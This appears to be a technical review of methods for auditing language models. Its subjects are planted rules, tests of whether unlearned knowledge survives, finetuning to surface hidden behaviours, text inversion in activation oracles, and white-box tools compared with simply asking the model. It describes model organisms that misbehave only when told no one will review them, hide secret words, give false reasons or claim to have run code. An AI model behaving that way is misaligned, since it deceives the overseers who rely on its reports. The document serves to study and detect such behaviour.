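A tester should first give the base model the same prompts, even when the material is invented. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used made-up facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", with eight possible answers to each question. The base model already ranked the intended answer first for 12.6% of the candidate facts, almost exactly the 12.5% expected by chance, and Zhou rejected those facts.

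Yes-or-no rules need a different screen. On 2,000 cars, half of them used, a base model with no relevant preference should score close to 50%. A score of 70% would mean that it already tends to follow the rule. A score of 30% would also be a warning, because it would mean that the model tends to follow the opposite rule and that its answers already depend on the right field.

Even if the base model doesn't follow the rule, somebody might guess it from the topic alone. A tester can measure this by asking several people or language models to name the rule from a description of the task, without access to the target model. If they succeed more often than chance, the rule is too obvious. Choosing rules at random helps, but simple ones are still easy to guess by luck. If a guesser knows that numeric fields split near the middle, there are only 20 possible rules with a depth of one (ten fields,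 each in two directions), so a blind guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

The model also has to apply the rule when questions are rephrased. Saka trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer format. The model recalled all of them in the exact training wording and 78% when Saka rephrased the questions. It recalled only 30% when the same questions came in a chat format. It could answer in that format, since it got 80% when the facts were in its prompt. A recovery method that questioned this model in a chat could miss most of what the model had learned. Pando's unseen test format guards against this for one format, and a tester should repeat the check in whatever format the recovery method uses.

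These checks matter for ready-made test models too. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the base model's. Only seven models passed. The model built to oppose AI regulation passed, but the one built to flatter and the one built to be secretly loyal to Russian interests failed. Other prompts might have brought out the behaviours in the six models that failed. Still, if a recovery method finds nothing in one of those six, the method may not be at fault.

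### Testing whether removed knowledge is still there

Developers face the reverse problem when they try to remove something from the weights. Machine unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. Afterwards the model answers questions on the subject badly, but it may still hold the knowledge. Researchers can test for this by finetuning the model briefly and checking whether the correct answers return. However, the model may have learned those answers from the finetuning itself.

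Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out an early design that separates the two explanations. They start with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If unlearning worked, a model from a world in which the right answer was 1949 should end up with weights that don't differ in any predictable way.

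Researchers can't compute this directly for a large model, so they estimate it by retraining. They randomly split the unlearned facts into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing. The facts must be independent, so that those in V can't be inferred from those in T. If unlearning only taught the model to suppress a whole class of answers, retraining on T should lift the suppression and bring back the answers in V too. If unlearning removed the facts in V, retraining on T can't restore them.

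Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They divided its accuracy on V by that of the original model after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the ratio was at least 88% for every method. Most of the knowledge had still been there. (The ratio can't drop to zero, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy.)

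They also checked that T did not teach V. They invented names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, slightly above chance, but picking the best of several runs pushes the number up. The same control for historical events would require a model that has never read about them, so for those facts the independence of T and V depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions.

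To see whether their test could find knowledge that was certainly present, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. A negative result is still weaker evidence than a positive one because, as Deeb and Roger accept, the test could miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place in the model.

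When they finetuned a model on the birthdays in the ordinary way and then unlearned them, two of the three methods left a ratio below 35%, which is close to guessing. Knowledge added by finetuning, such as a planted rule, may therefore be easier to erase than knowledge from the original training. The design also needs many independent facts, and a single rule doesn't provide them, because any labelled car teaches something about "yes if used". A tester would have to plant many unrelated rules in one model, unlearn them all, retrain on some and test the others.

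### What later retraining tests added

It is hard to make the retraining questions independent of the test questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors. They finetuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors improved significantly, though it had never seen anything about them. The questions evidently contain patterns that make the right options easier to pick. A retraining test on TOFU could therefore make a model appear to recover knowledge it never had.

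Prompts can also supply answers. Some evaluations use a computer search to find a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits of information. They estimate that getting 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions in one such evaluation right takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. To show that this can happen in practice, they optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test. Adding that string to an ordinary model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluators inject as little information as possible and state a limit in advance.

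Evaluators who inject too little information when they retrain a model can miss knowledge that is already in its weights. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited the weights of a small test model to suppress a secret it had memorised. When they trained the edited model on the secret itself, the secret came back within one to three steps, depending on the edit. When they trained it for 50 steps on related text that never mentioned the secret, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, still detected the memorised material perfectly, so an evaluator who relied on retraining with related text would have wrongly concluded that the secret was gone.

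*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern on TOFU. Retraining recovered a lot when the data included the forgotten examples and far less when it used indirect substitutes. The settings also mattered, as three of five optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) recovered nothing useful. The form of the sentences may matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences with a similar structure restored forgotten keywords after a few updates, in a case where sentences on the same topic restored none. To rule out hidden knowledge, an evaluator should probably match the format of the tested facts closely, then run the same retraining on a model that never knew them.

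Some evaluation tools already use a comparison model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a framework for models that process both images and text, includes measures that compare an unlearned model with one that never trained on the data to be forgotten. It offers retraining as a separate test. Gains from retraining are hard to interpret unless a model that never had the knowledge goes through the same retraining. For example, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that modest retraining raised accuracy on supposedly forgotten biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after one unlearning method and 30 after another. These gains are large, but the totals alone don't show how much of the knowledge survived unlearning and how much the model learned during retraining.

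Zhou instead retrains on the tested fact itself and relies entirely on comparing copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that have different training histories. One copy learns that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A control copy sees both names, but only in separate sentences. Another learns a wrong answer, that Myrorak's element is queltrium. All the copies then train on about 3,000 other facts, which makes them partly forget what they learned. Zhou then teaches every copy the right answer and measures how fast each one learns it. Since this final training is identical, any difference in speed must come from what the copies learned before.

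The copy that had once known the answer relearned it faster. Early in the retraining, the odds it gave to the right answer grew by about 19% more than the control's, and it needed about 18% fewer updates than a model learning the fact for the first time. The copy with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect is small, less than one update out of about four. The first copy also hadn't fully forgotten the answer, so it started retraining slightly ahead, but its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

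Slow relearning is weak evidence that a rule has gone from the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences from a layered artificial grammar, then finetuned them until they stopped using some of its rules. When the networks were trained on the original grammar again, most of the suppressed rules returned much faster than a new network could learn them, unless the finetuning had gone on long enough to remove this advantage. At the lowest layer of the grammar, however, a new network learned the rule within a few steps, and the finetuned one took longer because it had to undo the suppression first.

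### Finetuning a few parameters to find hidden behaviour

Kane and colleagues' main method, limited-parameter finetuning, raises the same question of whether finetuning reveals a behaviour or teaches it. The method is meant to find behaviours that a model shows only in circumstances an auditor might not think to try. The auditor finetunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, often between 3% and 25%. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs only a small change to show it everywhere, while other models have to learn it from scratch.

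A second language model scores how strongly the finetuned model shows the behaviour. Kane and colleagues divide this score by the score after the same finetuning with all the trainable parameters:

R = e(p) / e(1)

If R is close to 1, the small update worked about as well as the full one. Training too few parameters is uninformative because no model learns anything, and so is training all of them, because even models that never had the behaviour learn it.

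The training examples show the behaviour itself, so training on them could teach it rather than reveal that the model already had it. Deeb and Roger guarded against this by using independent facts, but this method has no such safeguard. The argument that training reveals the behaviour depends on comparisons with models that lack it, or with other behaviours in the same model.

The best-controlled comparison uses five pairs of models made from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaves, for example by not mentioning an obvious danger, only when its instructions say that nobody will review its answers. The other was trained on the same user requests, but always with good answers. Kane and colleagues gave both models 450 examples of the bad behaviour without any mention of review. With 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted it more strongly in every pair. Ten attempts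 to bring out the behaviours through prompting had shown no difference between the models.

One weakness is that the control models had been trained to give good answers under exactly the conditions where the others misbehaved. This may have made them harder to corrupt, which could explain part of the gap. Two further experiments make this less worrying. In one, the researchers trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviours, and four of them came close to full strength only on their own behaviour. In the other, the seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening picked up related behaviours more readily than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, which had no special training to resist them. For instance, the model that protects animals learned more easily to push vegan substitutes on people who had asked for meat recipes.

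The evidence from models with naturally occurring behaviours is more mixed. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation. It reached nearly its full level of distress with 15% to 25% of a LoRA add-on's parameters, while two comparable models without this habit did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B occasionally claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. But Kane and colleagues had no control model for this comparison, and fabricating a result may be easier for any model to learn than recommending drugs, which safety training discourages. Running the same three sets of examples on a model that doesn't fabricate results would help to settle this.

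Even a well-controlled difference in learning speed doesn't show that the behaviour was already there. The model trained on text about Axolotl, but not to write in its style, also learned that style faster. Limited-parameter finetuning could presumably flag such a model too. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour from the start and doesn't identify what triggers it. If a language model favoured used cars only when its input contained a certain product code, an auditor who already suspected the preference might be able to confirm it this way, but would still have to find the code.

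## Ruling out answers recovered from the input text

After planting a rule and confirming that the model uses it, a tester can try to recover the rule. If the recovery tool describes activations in words, the tester first needs to rule out text inversion, in which the tool reconstructs the prompt and answers from that. How likely this is depends on how the tool works and what its developers trained it to do.

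### How verbalizers read activations

A model's activations at one word position and layer form a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A verbalizer inserts some of the target model's vectors into a second model while that model processes its own prompt. The text the second model then writes is the description. The second model is usually a copy of the target or base model, so that the vectors mean roughly the same thing in both.

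*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can work without training. In one test, they ran a model on a sentence mentioning the United States and saved the vector at the word "States". They then ran the model on the prompt "The largest city in x", replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue. The answer counted as right if New York City appeared in the next 20 tokens. On six of 12 such tasks, the method did significantly better than a probe trained on the activations.

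The saved vector may contain little more than "United States", because the layers after the replacement can look up the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. They guarantee only that nothing else from the original sentence can enter the computation after the replacement.

Patchscopes also gives the second model vectors in a place where it never received them during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents finetuning as the remedy. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned the second model on activations paired with questions and answers, calling the method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). The target model reads an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by a conversation. LIT takes the target model's vectors at layer 15, inserts them at the start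 of the second model, and trains the second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Pan and colleagues saw that the second model could answer by recovering the instruction's words from the activations. For some examples, they therefore gave it only the activations from the conversation, not those from the instruction. This makes recovering the words harder but doesn't prevent it, since the conversation's activations also carry information about the instruction that came before.

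Activation oracles extend LIT to more varied tasks. An oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each vector from the target model. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to a twentieth of its length before adding it. This keeps v's direction and lets one oracle read layers whose vectors differ greatly in length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as LIT does, but at this layer the vectors at the question marks grew 100,000-fold during training.

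Researchers still use oracles built this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking one whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The text of the prompt could influence the oracle's answer, since a prompt that looks like a test would suggest the answer to anyone who read it.

### Why oracles learn to reconstruct text

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. About 64,000 were questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset about instructions, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict up to 50 tokens before or after the position of the activations.

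In half of these predictions, the oracle has to produce words that came before the activation. Those words are already in the target model's prompt, and attention has carried information about them into the activation, so training on them strengthens text inversion, the recovery of input text from activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that on ordinary web text the preceding words are often enough to predict the next ones too, so predicting the next words doesn't necessarily require reading the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues kept the words to be predicted separate from those whose activations the oracle received. This prevents the oracle from copying a word from the activation at that word's own position, but it can still recover neighbouring words from the activations it receives.

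An oracle can also answer the yes-or-no questions by reconstructing the input text. If it can reconstruct a film review, it can say whether the review is positive without learning anything else about the target model. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that this text inversion would solve many of the tasks if the oracle received activations from the whole sequence, so they used a single activation for two-thirds of the examples.

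Practice at recovering text also seems to help such an oracle read other information. Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and used 60% of them to train the oracle to predict nearby words. Most test scores rose, although their main tests ask for information that is not in the prompt. Still, the training data makes text inversion a likely explanation for a right answer, so each test has to rule it out.

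Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which have a different objective. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for a small error. This doesn't directly reward the first model for producing nearby words, but quoting the text probably makes the activation easier to rebuild, so the model may still have an incentive to do it.

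### A benchmark that text alone can solve

Li and colleagues asked whether a common test of verbalizers needs activations at all. In this test, called feature extraction, the verbalizer has to name a fact about whatever the target model is reading about, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared LIT and Patchscopes with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and the question, but no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

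| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations from every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only reader | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it had one attempt at each question for every layer where the activation could be inserted, and only one attempt had to be right. LIT beat the text-only reader on some kinds of fact. On Llama, for example, it named the athlete's sport 84% of the time, against 76% for the text-only reader. But the text-only reader did better on other kinds of fact, and overall the activations gave no advantage.

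This shows that the benchmark can't establish whether LIT was reconstructing text, since a model that knows Japan's currency needs only the word "Japan" to name it.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how much two texts share the same word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Reconstructions from the activations at every position scored about 95. Those from a single activation scored between 3 and 13, though they often kept the sentence's structure. For example, a phrase about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

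Next, an ordinary Llama model answered the questions from the reconstructions. It averaged 0.64 with reconstructions made from every activation, the same as LIT, and about 0.31 at best with those made from one activation. Patchscopes had scored 0.38 with many attempts, but only about 0.10 when Li and colleagues limited it to one pair of layers, which is the fairer comparison.

The reconstructions could contain something about the model beyond its input, but Li and colleagues think this unlikely because they trained the rebuilding model only to reproduce the exact text. So a tool could match these verbalizers using only text inversion, although the experiment can't show that LIT or Patchscopes works that way.

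*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion as a method in its own right. One model reconstructs text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. Anyone can then read the text to see what the answer is based on. This method could find the car model's rule only if the rule somehow appeared in the reconstructed text.

### Holding the visible words fixed

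Jakkli and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the words near an activation do not reveal the answer. They tested Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, mostly on Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

One test used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked information needed to solve it. A question about a swimming pool, for instance, gave either its length and width or only its floor area. The test used 54 neutral fragments of the model's written reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that fit both versions equally well. The oracle received activations only from the fragment and had to classify whether information was missing. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time, and when something was missing, it never identified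 what.

This is strong evidence that the oracle was responding to the fragment, but it's also possible that the activations didn't contain the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which later adapted the test, describes these as questions where the model doesn't recognise that anything is missing. Training a simple probe on the same activations would help to settle this. If the probe could separate the two versions and the oracle couldn't, the oracle would have missed information that was in the activations.

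Another test concerned backtracking, when a model changes course partway through its reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of arithmetic reasoning and kept turning points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around the turn, in one case just "-4006.", and had to explain what was about to happen. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. The team then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 answers.

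How many answers a language model can recover from the text depends heavily on how much text it is given. Given only the tokens around the turn, a model got none of 181 cases right, but it got 51 right when it was also given the user's question. A tester who had run only the first comparison would have credited the activations with many answers that could be worked out from the question.

The remaining 5% is suggestive at best, because some of those answers may be lucky guesses and a stronger reader might have recovered more of them from the text. The filter can wrongly exclude answers that an oracle read from the model's internal state if they can also be recovered from the text.

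To test what the oracle's answers depended on, the team edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, then had the oracle read the activations at the same words as before. In one case, a check that 17 × 23 = 391 originally used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the words it was reading. Across the 15 edited cases, every time the oracle updated correctly, it repeated a keyword from the text just before those words.

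Jakkli and colleagues did find some signal:

- Given four possible reasons for a change of course, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. There were just 15 questions, so the gap comes to about three answers.
- The oracle predicted neighbouring words better than a language model that saw the same fragment. Its lead was much larger for the previous words (45% against 19.5%) than for the next ones (38% against about 30%). Recovering previous words is text inversion, so the larger lead says little about the model's internal state.
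- When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, the oracle noticed a change before the text showed one. A language model that read the nearly identical output noticed nothing.

The pirate test is the most convincing of the three, because the internal state changed even though the text barely did. It is also an easy case, since the researchers had inserted a single concept directly into the activations. Finetuning can have a similar effect, as when Wang and colleagues' add-ons pushed the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text. But a rule such as "yes if used, no if new" may not shift the activations so uniformly.

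### Questions built to resist text inversion

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) responds to these results with new training data and tests. The researchers attribute part of the problem to Pan and colleagues' questions, which often ask about details of a complicated prompt. An oracle can answer such questions only by reconstructing the prompt or guessing.

Their replacement starts from the target model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, such as which method the model is about to try. It is told to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. The oracle receives activations from the first part only, and the correct answer comes from the second part.

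The researchers also trained the oracle to predict nearby words in the target model's own writing instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 evaluations. In one, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens preceded by different text, and the test checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. In others, it must find a word the model is concealing, or predict what the model would answer if someone interrupted its reasoning.

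On a scale that corrects for guessing, the average score rose from 0.244 for the original recipe to 0.435. Swapping in the new questions alone raised it from 0.244 to 0.310. The test with identical tokens was among those that improved markedly. But the researchers call the gains in capability "marginal" and put more weight on the oracle's being less vague and better at following instructions.

Sonnet was told to write new questions that are hard to answer from the text, but that instruction doesn't guarantee that the questions resist text inversion. A tester who borrows this method should give each question to a text-only reader and drop any that it answers correctly.

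Using identical tokens at the chosen positions doesn't completely rule out text inversion. The earlier text still differs, and attention carries traces of it forward, so an oracle could pass by recovering words from further back. Passing shows that the oracle uses more than the words at those positions, but the extra information could still be only about other words.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that received all the text up to the same point but no activations, and it performed similarly. They ran this experiment only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. The result is unsurprising because the oracle and the target model were copies of the same network, so a copy that reads the same text can compute much the same activations. This matters less when the target model is finetuned and the text-only version isn't, because the text-only version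 then lacks the weights that the test is about.

### What a text-only reader can show

Every test of a verbalizer should include a text-only reader. The reader needs all the text that could have influenced the activations, including earlier turns of a conversation. It should also get as many attempts as the verbalizer and enough tokens to answer. Li and colleagues note that their 20-token limit held back ordinary chat models, which tend to start with a preamble, while LIT had learned in training to answer briefly. Training the reader on the same questions as the verbalizer, with text in place of activations, would remove that difference. The reader must not already have the planted rule in its weights, so for the car model it should be the base model or an unrelated one.

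A fair test also gives the verbalizer enough activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested the original oracle on explaining backtracking and scored its answers out of five. The oracle averaged 1.26 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With around 20, it matched an ordinary model that had the full text. But more activations also make the text easier to reconstruct, as Li and colleagues' BLEU scores show, so the text-only comparison matters more as the verbalizer's input grows.

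If the verbalizer and the reader score the same, the test gives no evidence that the activations contributed anything. A higher score for the verbalizer is harder to interpret. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a clear example from a task that involved identifying hidden attributes of a document, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 ways, giving it either the document or descriptions of four to eight of its activations. For almost every wording, the model did better with the descriptions.

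That is good evidence that the descriptions contained something this reader hadn't gotten from the text. But the essay's word choices and mistakes contain clues to the writer's native language, and a specialist might well spot them. The activations may just have made those clues easier to use. That could be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't mean the method had found something training put in the weights.

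The same problem arises with the car model. Suppose a text-only reader names the right field for 10% of models and a verbalizer names it for 25%. The extra 15 points could come from the rule in the weights, from a weak text-only reader, or from the verbalizer's prior knowledge. Testing for prior knowledge requires a separate control. An auditor might also have gotten the same answers just by asking the model.

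### Same prompt, different weights

Researchers who study finetuned models can run a stricter test than Jakkli and colleagues could. They can keep every token of the prompt the same and change only the weights. If a tool then gives different answers for different models, the difference can't have come from the input text.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) finetuned three copies of each of four open models to play the guessing game that Karvonen and colleagues used, with "moon", "ship" and "snow" as the secret words. All three copies of a model received the same prompts, which asked for the secret and contained none of the words. The researchers then described the copies' activations with the natural language autoencoder built for the original model, without retraining it.

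At positions that were identical across the three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because reconstructing the same prompt would give the same answer for every copy. A general habit of mentioning the moon can't explain it either, because that would show up for all three.

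The comparison holds only for activations from before the models begin to write. The models' replies contain hints, and a tool that reconstructed a hint about the night sky from later activations could guess "moon" without finding the word in them.

A secret word is also simpler than a rule. A model that conceals "moon" may represent the moon at many positions whatever the prompt, while a car model has to connect a field with a decision. Torrielli and colleagues show that a description can include information from finetuning, but they don't show that it can state how a model decides.

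A tester could apply the same design to the car models by giving identical descriptions to one model that approves only used cars and another that approves only new ones. A tool that relies on the text alone will report the same rule for both models and be right about at most one, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs.

Even then, a tool could report a rule without having found it. Just before a model answers, its activations probably contain the coming yes or no, so the tool could recover "used" from the text and "yes" from the activations and combine them into "yes if used". To prevent this, the tester can choose cars on which two different rules agree. For example, a used car from 2011 gets a yes under both "yes if used" and "yes if built before 2013". The two models then have the same text and answer, so a tool that tells them apart must be using some other difference between them.

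## Ruling out answers the model would give if asked

A tool that can tell two car models apart when their prompts and answers match may still reveal nothing we couldn't learn by asking the model. Crediting the tool for that information is the elicitation confounder, and Zhong and colleagues complain that many evaluations of white-box methods don't control for it.

The obvious control is to ask the same models for their reasons. If a white-box tool names the right field for 80 of 100 car models, but 85 of them give the right field when asked, then asking works better than the tool. This comparison would reveal little about models that hide their reasons, which are the ones auditors worry about, so a good test needs models that differ in how honestly they explain themselves.

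### Truthful, false and missing explanations

A third of Pando's 720 models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add a short true reason, such as "yes, because the car is used". The rest learned to give the right answer followed by a false reason. To write the false reasons, Zhong and colleagues generated a second decision tree for each model, as deep as the real one but using none of its fields. A model that decides by the car's condition might approve a used BMW "because the interior is cloth".

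To ask a model for its reason, the researchers start its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens. Models that never learned to explain themselves often add nothing useful.

Every method starts with ten random descriptions and the model's answers to them, and has to predict the model's answers to 90 more. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, along with the model's explanations or a tool's output, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the 90 descriptions. The examples and instructions are the same for every method, so only the extra information differs.

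The white-box tools work in several ways:

- The gradient method scores each field by its gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) computes a similar score but changes the rules for working backwards through the network.
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which shows the words the model would predict if it stopped there.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features, each with a short description such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing follows the influence of similar features from the input to the answer.

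### The most that internal evidence can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any white-box method can improve on black-box evidence. The proposition uses these symbols:

- D is the set of queries with the model's answers, here ten of them.
- V is the explanation the model gives when asked.
- W is the output of the white-box method.
- X is a new description, and Y is the model's answer to it (1 for yes, 0 for no).
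- A(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach on new descriptions using D and V, and A(D, V, W) is the highest it could reach with W as well.

The proposition is:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the answer Y once D, V and X are known. It is expressed in nats, and a fair coin flip has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

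The lower limit is zero because a predictor can always ignore W. For the upper limit, let p be the probability of yes given D, V and X. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is

max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + |p − ½|

Learning W moves the probability from p to some new value q. The gain in accuracy is the average of |q − ½| − |p − ½|, which can't exceed the average of |q − p|. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

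|q − p| ≤ √(½ · KL(q‖p))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average of this KL term is exactly I(Y; W | D, V, X). That completes the proof.

The limit is most useful when the information is zero. If a model that evaluates cars truthfully explains that it approves only used ones, then V and X determine Y, so W adds no information and no white-box method can do better than asking the model.

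The limit rules out very little unless W supplies almost no information. In Pando's main comparison, RelP raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. An ideal predictor could gain that much only if W supplied at least 2 × 0.047² = 0.0044 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin flip (0.69 nats). A tool that supplied all 0.69 nats would have a limit of 59 points, more than the 50 points between guessing and perfect accuracy.

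The experiments also depart slightly from the proposition, because only the agent that asks the model receives V. The white-box agents never see the explanations. This matters most when the explanations are false. A false reason in Pando never mentions a field that the true rule uses, so an ideal predictor that knew this would eliminate the fields it mentions. GPT-5.1 wasn't told how Zhong and colleagues had constructed the false reasons.

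### What ten queries were enough to predict

The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent, averaged over cars, films and policy decisions. The 90% confidence intervals are roughly two percentage points either way.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (queries alone) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
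| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. Asking might have worked even better with longer replies, since a ten-token reply has room for "the car is used" but probably not for a reason with three fields and their cut-offs.

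When the model's explanations were false, asking the model did worse than ignoring what it said. Fields from the false rule appeared in the agent's guesses 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% by chance. RelP was nearly as accurate as before, and its guesses included the false fields about as often as expected by chance.

Of the other white-box tools, neither the sparse autoencoder nor the logit lens reliably improved on the queries alone, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy in two of the three groups. Zhong and colleagues tried several other ways of choosing which autoencoder features to show GPT-5.1, but none worked.

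RelP's advantage also depends on how complicated the rule is. For rules with one field, the queries alone gave 94.4% when the models offered no explanation, which left little room for improvement. RelP added about 6.5 points for rules with two or three fields. For rules with four fields, all the methods scored between 57% and 61%.

Accuracy is a demanding measure, because a method can find the right fields and still predict badly if it gets a cut-off wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report field F1, which checks only the fields. Let P (precision) be the share of the fields a method names that really affect the answer, and R (recall) the share of the fields that affect the answer that the method names. Then

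F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model bases its decisions on condition and price, and a method lists condition, price and year. Then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Zhong and colleagues change one field at a time 10,000 times and count only the fields that alter the model's answer more than 1% of the time. A method's score therefore doesn't drop if it omits a field that is in the planted tree but never affects the answer.

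For models without explanations, RelP's field F1 was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the queries alone. This 16.8-point lead is much larger than its lead in accuracy. The difference is clearest for rules with four fields, where RelP scored 56.7% against 34.0%. About four in five of the fields it named there were right, but it missed more than half of the fields that mattered. The named fields could be quite useful to an auditor who can test them further, even though the resulting rule predicts little better than a coin flip.

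### Which fields are present and which ones decide

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues took 80 car models that had not learned to explain their answers and scored how strongly each tool pointed to each of the five two-valued fields, such as condition and colour. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

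For RelP, whether the rule used a field explained 55.5% of the variation in scores, while the field's identity explained only 3.4%. The plain gradient showed the same pattern more weakly, at 19.0% and 5.3%. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 46.8% and whether the rule used it explained only 2.3%. The logit lens in effect gave certain fields high scores in every car model, whatever the rule.

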